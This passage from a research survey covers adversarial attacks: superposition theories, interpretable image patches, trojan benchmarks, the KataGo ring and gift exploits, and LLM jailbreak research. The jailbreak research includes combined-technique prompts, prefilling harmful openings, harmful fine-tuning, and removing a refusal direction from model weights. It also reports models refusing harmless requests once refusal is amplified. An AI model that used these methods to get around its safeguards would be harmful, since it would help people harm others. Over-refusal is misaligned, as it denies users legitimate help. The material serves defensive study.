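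When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were groups, the network stored each group at a right angle to the rest. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. They also found that correlations between inputs caused attacks to transfer. When the inputs varied independently, networks that started from different random weights arranged the groups differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs in certain pairs of groups were made to occur together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all of the groups in a ring, every network settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

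They then inserted a similar narrow layer into image classifiers. For each successful attack, they compared how far the image moved toward each uninvolved class with how far the overlaps predicted it would move. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer represented the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, but 0.16 when it used ten. Attacks still succeeded on networks with wider layers, so something other than this kind of overlap must explain much of their vulnerability. The networks with the narrowest layers were also poor classifiers, with 59% accuracy on clean images compared with 89% for those with the widest.

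Networks without any added narrow layer showed the same range. The correlation was 0.14 with light weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, and 0.79 with heavy weight decay, which made the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable, which seems right. Their image tests cover only the final layer, where each class has a known direction. Overlaps between unnamed features in earlier layers might explain more, but measuring them requires finding the features first.

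The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabeled-image experiment this way: an attack activates overlapping combinations of features that are useful on real images, so a new network can learn from them. Correlations in the data would also lead separately trained networks to pack their features in similar ways, so the data matters in both accounts. They differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a pattern in the images. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label.

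The cause affects what a defender should try. If the patterns are at fault, the defender has to stop the network from using them and accept lower accuracy. If superposition is at fault, a network with more room might keep the patterns and still be robust. Gorton and Lewis are not optimistic about giving up superposition, because it lets a network do the work of a much larger one.

### Attacks designed to be readable

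People can't learn from these experiments what to look out for in a photograph, because the attacks look like noise and knowing that a network relies on some fragile feature does not help anyone name it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tried to build attacks that people could describe. They took the idea from animals such as the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have spots that look like eyes and startle predators. This trick works on many predators in many settings and is easy to explain.

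Their method uses BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures in a series of steps. The attacker does not adjust pixels directly but changes the values inside one of the generator's layers, which alters larger elements of the picture such as shapes, colors and textures. In the most successful version, the generator produces a square patch covering a sixteenth of the image, and the attacker pastes it into a photograph. The search looks for the internal change δ that minimizes

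E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target label) + R ].

Here x is a photograph, t a random distortion such as a blur or rotation, and l a random position. The function A pastes the distorted patch into the photograph, C is the classifier, and L is its loss on the label the attacker wants. R penalizes fine, noisy patterns. Because E averages over photographs, distortions and positions, a patch scores well only if it is a universal attack, one that doesn't depend on the exact pixels of a single image.

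A patch that makes a network classify an image as a fly might just be a picture of a fly, which would reveal nothing. Casper and colleagues therefore added optional penalties that push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some particular kind of object other than the target. They generated patches until they had 250 that the classifier did not label as the target when shown on their own. They compared these with several variants, including patches made by adjusting pixels directly. The pixel patches were the least effective attacks, so making patches easier for people to interpret did not make them weaker on this task.

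The patches also still worked when printed. From 100 new patches, the team chose the ten that worked best on a computer, printed them and photographed each beside nine household objects, including a banana and a toaster. The classifier gave the target label an average probability of 31%, though this varied widely between photographs.

These patches transferred less reliably between networks. To attack a network without using its weights, the team built patches against a group of other networks and then tried them on the one they wanted to attack. The team counted a patch as working if that network gave the target label an average probability above 10%. "A sizable fraction" of the roughly 64 patches of each type met that threshold, but many failed. So an attack can be easy for a person to describe and work across many images, and still depend heavily on the network it was built for.

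### The traffic light and the bee

A description of a patch is only a guess about why it works. A patch with colored circles may fool the network because of the circles or because of a hidden pattern that the search also added. Casper and colleagues tested their descriptions by replacing the patch with an ordinary photograph of a similar object. No one has optimized such a photograph against the network, so if it causes the predicted mistake, the description must be at least partly right.

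Their best-known example began with patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches contained colored circles that reminded the team of a traffic light, so they pasted a picture of one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's output went from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly". Other patches, which turned Indian elephants into African elephants, contained a lot of blue, and pasting in a blue object had the same effect.

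These are discoveries about the network, since no one would have guessed that a traffic light turns a bee into a fly. They are weaker evidence about how often the method works. The researchers chose which pairs of classes to try, looked through the patches for anything resembling a natural object, and then chose the pictures to paste. For three of the four cases they present, they limited themselves to ten pictures. They then tried the chosen picture on 50 photographs of the original class and showed the six where the target label's probability rose most. They give average probabilities for those six, but no success rate for all 50 photographs or for all the pairs they tried.

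Six images out of 50 is 12%, but the published examples would look much the same if the traffic light fooled the classifier on nearly every bee image. A developer would need the actual success rate to judge how urgent the problem is, and anyone comparing this tool with others would need it too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is only a proof of concept.

They made one comparison, with a common way to visualize what a network associates with a class, which is to generate an image that maximizes the network's score for that class. The images generated for "fly" contained little that looked like a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". This makes sense, because the generated images show what the network associates with flies in general, while the patches show what makes it label a picture of a bee as a fly. But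 the test was not blind. The people who judged the generated images already knew which object they were looking for, and they had their own method to promote.

### Planting faults to test the tools

Part of this problem comes from leaving the key choices to people. In 2022, Casper and two coauthors described a fully automatic search for pictures to paste, so nobody has to hunt through patches for familiar objects. This also makes the search easier to run on many classes. But automation does not solve the other part of the problem. Nobody knows how many describable faults a normal network contains, so a tool that finds three could have found all of them or missed hundreds.

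The team's answer was to plant faults by training a network to make a particular mistake whenever a particular trigger appears, which is known as implanting a trojan. For instance, the network might label any photograph that contains a fork as a cat. People who don't know the trigger then try to identify it with an interpretability tool. The 2021 paper announced a benchmark based on this idea, and Casper and others published more rigorous tests of this kind in 2023.

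A test with planted faults has a right answer, unlike the traffic light experiment. Researchers can use it to count failures as well as successes and to compare tools fairly. It also guards against accepting an explanation because it sounds plausible, a common mistake in this field. Finding planted faults is therefore a better intermediate milestone than producing a few striking examples.

The test covers only triggers that have a name, because the researcher has to choose one that a person can name. A tool that recovers every planted fork can find faults of that kind, and might also find accidental ones like the traffic light. Its score doesn't measure whether it can find fragile patterns that nobody could have planted on purpose because nobody can describe them.

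### What a search for describable failures leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a network relies on patterns people cannot recognize, any explanation that people can understand must leave those patterns out and so be inaccurate. Many explanation methods smooth or simplify their output to make it look sensible, which, on this view, hides part of what the network is using.

There is some evidence that people can make some sense of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people saw adversarial images and picked from a list the label they thought a computer had given. For most of the images they did much better than chance. But picking the machine's answer from a list is easier than noticing unprompted that something is wrong, which is what a developer looking for unknown faults has to do. Casper and colleagues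 make the same point about their own patches, where a viewer who knows the target class may see traces of it they would otherwise miss.

Changing the network may be more promising than changing the explanation. Adversarial training tends to make a network's internal features easier for people to recognize, which is why Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers to help make their patches readable. People may be able to describe a larger share of such a network's failures. But this would be true only of the retrained network, which would also make more mistakes on clean images. Most classifiers in use would still have the patterns ordinary training gives them.

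A list of describable faults in those classifiers is useful but incomplete, and it is hard to measure how much it misses. A developer who learned about the traffic light could add pictures of bees near traffic lights to the training data and check whether the mistake went away. An attacker could still exploit the patterns in the mislabeled images without knowing what they are.

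## A Go strategy that beats superhuman programs

The board game Go is a good test of how much being able to describe a failure helps a defender. In 2022, a research team discovered that KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, reliably loses one kind of fight that amateurs handle easily. People can explain the mistake in a few sentences, and KataGo's developer and two research groups have since tried to fix it.

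Go suits this kind of test in other ways too. An attacker may play any legal move. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, whereas people had to in the bird-or-bicycle contest and the injury project. Resisting attacks also should not conflict with playing well, because a program that no opponent could beat would be the best player.

### How KataGo chooses a move

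Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

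Given a board position, KataGo's neural network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible next move. The program then reads ahead by trying promising moves, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and exploring the best lines further. Each step of this search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program reads ahead. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the network and the search together play better than the network alone. KataGo therefore plays games against itself using search, trains the network to predict the stronger moves that the search finds, and repeats the process.

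In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the network they attacked was, without search, about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end home computers.

### A trick that one rule removed

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires less than white-box access, since the attacker only has to run the network on chosen positions. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early versions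 of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one data-center graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. People would normally treat the stray stones as dead and give the area to KataGo. But under the rules KataGo was using, dead stones count until someone captures them, and an area that contains them scores no points for the player who controls it.

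The team fixed this with a handwritten rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie in territory it cannot lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. A short rule was enough because all of KataGo's earlier losses to the adversary depended on one identifiable move, a pass made too early.

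### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program in the same way, and it found a different way to win. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could easily capture the small group inside and save the ring. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

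This "cyclic attack" won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search reduced the adversary's win rate slowly, to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in sets of 50 games. The team estimates that training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, which is good evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness. A program that was better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

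Other Go programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, did much better after studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

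The adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong against other programs, whereas Pelrine could adapt the strategy to each opponent. The weakness he exploited was easy to describe, and many Go programs shared it. The patches that Casper and colleagues made for image classifiers were also easy to describe, but many of them failed on other networks.

### Three ways to define robustness

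Several members of the first team also worked on *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). Go has no natural equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, and no one expects a program to play perfectly, so the paper proposes three definitions of a successful defense.

A program is human-robust if letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions would not consistently produce a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight and must improve on the program deliberately rather than by luck. A program can meet this standard and still lose to a much stronger opponent, since an ordinary player couldn't have saved those games either. KataGo fails the standard because an amateur told to take over at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring.

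Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against a program, using no more search than the program does. As with other tests of robustness, researchers can only find upper bounds on it. One bound is the computing power used to train the program itself, because repeating that training should produce an equal opponent, which would win half the time. An attack that wins most games with a small fraction of that computing power therefore indicates a real weakness.

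Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, the team let each program play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program is not finding its mistake by reading ahead.

### Training on the ring

Wu had already begun a defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This mild form of adversarial training worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of games against it without any search, according to the researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. With 32 visits of search, KataGo won all 50 games.

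Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much defensive training. They report that the further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defense. The new adversaries still won by capturing a ring, though a larger and more oblong one.

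The handwritten positions may have been too few or too similar, so Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defense with nine rounds of attack and response. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played the adversary in 18% of the training games and itself in the rest.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the earlier adversaries. But the adversary from the end of the ninth round could beat it, and so could a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions. The new adversary started from an early stage of the original one, before it had learned the ring attack, and learned that attack again on its own.

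| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, handwritten positions | Retuned cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more handwritten positions | Retuned cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
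| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |

(The 10% in the first row is a later estimate of the figure that Wang and colleagues put at 14%.)

The last row shows the clearest benefit. At 512 visits, which is already superhuman, the fresh adversary won 81% of its games, but at 4,096 visits it won only 4% and further training stopped helping. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at that level. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the program searched much more. Running the defended program with plenty of search therefore makes it much safer from attacks trained with little compute. But the ninth-round adversary, which took about five times as much compute to train, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

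The percentages for training compute somewhat understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defense, because they are shares of a total that includes the ordinary training that made KataGo strong. By the team's figures, the program that went through nine rounds of defense had used 28,296 chip-days in total, 21,681 of them before the defense began, so the nine rounds added about 6,600. The fresh adversary's 1,401 chip-days are 5% of the total, but about a fifth of the compute used for defense.

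The defenders used 18 times as much computing power to produce attacks for KataGo to train on as to teach it to resist them. Finding a new attack also takes an attacker a lot of computing power, but the attacker has to find only one, while the defenders have to find every variant that an attacker might.

The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the network from before the defense won 66% of its games against the defended one. In principle, robustness and strength don't conflict in Go, but a network of fixed size that plays nearly a fifth of its practice games against a bizarre opponent may learn less about normal ones.

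### Testing a suspected cause

The researchers could tell that nearly all of the new attacks were versions of the old one because people could recognize the ring. The fresh adversary, for example, builds a long, thin ring and leaves many of its own stones open to capture on the next move. Win rates alone would have shown only that one more attack had succeeded. Once the team knew that unrelated programs shared the same failure, it could ask what those programs had in common.

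All the programs known to be vulnerable were convolutional networks, although two were closed-source and can only be said to have probably been. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighboring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu proposed an explanation based on this in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a blog post about the attack. A network might count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This would work for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total could travel all the way around, and the network would count the same liberties two or three times. Handling rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and large rings are too rare in training to make that worthwhile. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to span them.

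KataGo's inputs are consistent with this. They mark stones with one, two or three liberties, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which describes the program's design. The network has to compute any larger number itself, and a big ring usually has more than three liberties until the fight is nearly over.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was to blame by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate any point on the board to any other. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the mistake from a convolutional program. They estimated that it played as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

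The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, with no retraining, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, and a retuned one won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. The training compute is not comparable with the figures in the table, because the transformer had received so little training that the adversary's total was over four times as high. This hardly matters for the question of cause, since a network without convolutional layers made the same mistake.

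That leaves self-play as a likely cause, in the team's view, though they do not rule out deep learning more generally. A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If both sides misjudge rings, neither is likely to build one, so the mistake does not lead to losses. Training against a varied population of opponents might avoid this, but the team did not test any such methods.

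*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that complicates both conclusions. It compares a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Each played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Convolution may therefore make the problem worse, even though a network without it can also fail. But nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network, and the record of the other defenses suggests that retraining would make it win more often.

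Both of these networks also learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play. The convolutional one still lost to the ring attack. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may reflect a general lack of skill. But the result suggests that self-play leaves programs vulnerable mainly because it produces few large rings, and that training on human games, where large rings are presumably also rare, leaves the same weakness.

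### Why the description did not lead to a fix

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion of the first results, describes two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some adversarial training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary to exploit another one. The results of the defenses suggest something in between. A few descriptions cover the successful attacks so far, but no one has managed to train away every version of even one of them, the ring.

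In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense experiments, Wu listed about ten of the ways in which rings differ. They include how large the ring is, whether it has an eye and how big the eye is, whether the group inside it is alive, dead or undecided, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside the first. Ten features with only two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations, and several of these have many more than two. An adversary finds one or two combinations that work and has no reason to look for the rest.

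Nearly all of these differences are irrelevant to a person. Tseng and colleagues found the variants about equally easy for people to defend against, because capturing the group inside works in each case. But the network seems to learn about particular arrangements of stones without connecting them. A human observer can aptly describe what the failures have in common as a "ring", but the network appears to have no single concept of a ring that training could correct.

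A handwritten rule like the one that stopped early passing would not easily work here. A program can detect a ring, but it would then have to judge who wins the fight around it, which is what the neural network is for. Wu gives an example of a familiar rule that can fail for rings. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is normally false and will not protect the group. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring can survive with two eyes that both look false by this test. Beginners get this wrong too, but most understand it once someone explains it.

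In the interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because he added so many examples by hand. He also called the problem "still unsolved" as a matter of research, since nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position. The first statement matters more to ordinary KataGo users, because their opponents are unlikely to search for the remaining errors. Attackers will search for them, and so far they have always found some.

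### The gift

Tseng and colleagues also trained a successful adversary that didn't use rings, starting from the same early stage as the fresh adversary above and playing against KataGo's December 2023 version. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training it took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This "gift attack" depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would return the board to an earlier position. KataGo adds a stone next to one already in danger, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would recreate the position from before the gift, so it is illegal. The adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had been dead. A person could avoid this by not offering the stones, which would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule.

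KataGo's inputs mark every move that superko currently forbids, so the program has information about the rule. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the version of the rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralized. Similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order. The version of the superko rule also almost never affects who wins.

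The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so reading ahead corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The gift attack is therefore less dangerous at high search, but it shows a limit of the defense. Wu's handwritten positions could only cover failures that people had already noticed, and nobody noticed this one until a program searched for it. He added examples of it to KataGo's training in February 2024.

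### Looking inside the network

A fuller account of how the network judges groups might help a defender more than a list of positions. Wang and colleagues began by comparing KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete on one and open on the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few of the network's channels (separate sets of values that cover the board) differed sharply. Wu's defensive training had changed activity in the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake. This evidence does not show what the channels compute or whether changing them directly would help.

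*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero reads ladders, which are long chases across the board, and proposes a similar study of the cyclic attack. It suggests starting with how a network counts eyes. The network only has to count to two, so its internal activity should be easier to interpret than when it tracks liberties. Such a study could test Wu's double-counting idea directly. The transformer's failure does not settle whether that idea is right, because a network that can process the whole board at once might still learn to add up liberties stone by stone.

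KataGo has since moved toward transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training them, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* later reported that KataGo had released transformer networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither page mentions rings. The earlier transformer was weaker than KataGo and had little training, so training an adversary against the new networks would be a much better test of whether architecture and scale can remove the weakness.

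## Jailbreaks: individual prompts and the causes behind them

KataGo's weights are public, so researchers could attack a frozen copy, retrain it and attack it again. People who look for jailbreaks mostly work with commercial language models, which they can reach only through a chat window and which developers keep changing. A collection of successful prompts therefore records how some models behaved at one time and soon goes out of date.

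In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested a popular role-play prompt from a website that collected jailbreaks. It made OpenAI's GPT-4 comply with 24 of 32 harmful requests, but Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in the same wording. The patch blocked only one style of attack. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested still worked on Claude.

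Wei and colleagues collected their data on each model within six days to limit the effect of updates. They also said they could confirm their explanations only indirectly for proprietary models. Once a developer replaces such a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

Developers can still use old jailbreak prompts to check that a new version of a model does not fail on them again, and researchers can look through them for a common cause. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several such causes, and the evidence has become more direct as they moved from testing models through chat windows to studying models with public weights.

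### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. For example, a prompt can add harmless-looking style instructions that leave little room for a refusal. This can work because training has penalized the model for ignoring harmless instructions, and because an abrupt refusal would be unlikely in ordinary text once a reply has begun cooperatively.

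To test this, they compared attacks with near copies that lacked the feature thought to make them work. When a prompt dictated a cooperative opening for the reply, GPT-4 complied with 7 of the 32 requests. It complied with 2 when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, and with 1 when there was no attack. When a prompt's rules excluded the usual language of refusal, it complied with 8 requests, but it complied with none when those rules were reversed. The difference between 7 and 2 could be due to chance, but the difference between 8 and 0 is unlikely to be.

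Mismatched generalization means a model can understand requests in forms its safety training never covered, because it learned language from far more varied text. GPT-4 complied with about a third of the requests when they were written in a common computer encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only one, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since safety training has to cover each new ability. They argued that safeguards have to be as capable as the model they protect. Ball and colleagues later proved a version of this claim for filters.

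The two ideas also helped them build stronger attacks. On Claude v1.3, three techniques succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used alone, and on 66% when combined. On GPT-4, the best combination worked on 94% of the 32 requests, and on 93% of another 317 that the researchers had not seen while designing it. This is better evidence for the two ideas than sorting known jailbreaks into two groups, because the ideas led to attacks that nobody had posted.

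This is still incomplete evidence about causes, because the experiments varied the prompts but not the training, and the two categories are so broad that almost any jailbreak fits one of them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood" and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examined the combined attacks again and found that a model blocked techniques used one at a time but not together, which it reports as support for mismatched generalization.

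### Safety training that stops after the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used open models, which let them examine what safety training had changed. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after that training. At each point in a harmful answer, they measured how much each model's two versions differed in their predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

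A model generates an answer one token at a time, so

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to one in a million and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will then almost never give the harmful answer by itself. But if an attacker gets the first token into the reply some other way, the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

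Another experiment shows why training might produce this shortcut. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers began its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2%. A model can finish a refusal convincingly without any safety training, so training only has to teach it the opening. Normal training methods do little to discourage the shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to refuse.

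The trained model was correspondingly fragile. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57%. Shallow training also helps explain why a little further training can undo a model's safety. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and they changed the predictions for the first few tokens most. In a longer run, the rate reached 89%, but only 4.6% when those early predictions were kept close to the original ones. This constraint protects a model only while its developer controls the retraining, so it does not help once the weights are public. But the experiment tested the suspected cause directly, which Wei and colleagues could not do.

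Qi and colleagues then tried to make the training deeper by retraining Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
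| Repeated sampling with varied settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Text added to the request by gradient search, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Text added to the request by gradient search, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its answers won 49.5% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The defense nearly stopped attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, a situation almost identical to the new training examples. Gradient search, which can try other approaches, still succeeded almost one time in five. These attacks also predated the defense, and an attacker who knew about the new training might have done better.

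Later work has extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal signal that the reply is harmful becomes clearer. The researchers inserted, partway through the reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and the signal was easiest to read there. Shallow training therefore seems to leave the model with usable information about harm that does not affect what it writes.

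### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal activity that turns a harmful request into a refusal. At each layer, a model represents each token by a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point x in a space with many dimensions. They averaged these points over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

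r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

The result is a direction in that space. If r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, then

x − (x · r̂) r̂

is the point with its component along that direction removed and everything else left alone. Removing the direction throughout the network greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 open chat models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous.

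They also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79% of the time. The edited Llama-2 7B complied only 23% of the time with its usual safety instructions, but 80% without them. The team also showed that jailbreak strings found by gradient search suppress the direction as the model processes a request.

Changing one thing inside the model made refusals disappear or appear as predicted, which is much stronger evidence than a set of successful prompts. But the first practical use of the discovery was to switch refusals off, which anyone with a model's weights could now do cheaply.

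Later studies found that "single direction" was too simple a description. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several directions that each control refusal and hardly affect one another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Strengthening any of them raised the refusal rate in nearly the same way, for both harmless and harmful requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in the other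 categories. The original experiment had therefore found an effective way to control refusals, but had not identified everything that causes them.

*Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal activity. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If this holds widely, a monitor could use that internal signal to detect harmful requests even when the model complies.

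### Reasoning models

Newer models often write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to decide whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models of this kind on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. If a model decided before it began to reason, all the chains for one request should lead to similar results. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain varied much less than the full set of answers to the same request, so the reasoning influences the decision.

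The researchers then looked at 32 requests per model for which the chain of thought clearly determined the outcome. In one small model, trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the matter. An opening that described a criminal request as something the model was trying to work out led to an average compliance score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one that described it as something a person was asking led to a score of 0. The same sentences had a similar effect on another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For these requests, the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in the first words of a reply seems to have moved to the first words of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason explicitly about safety rules, reached its decisions more gradually.

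Removing the refusal direction still made all four models more compliant. But it worked less reliably than on older chat models, and it typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

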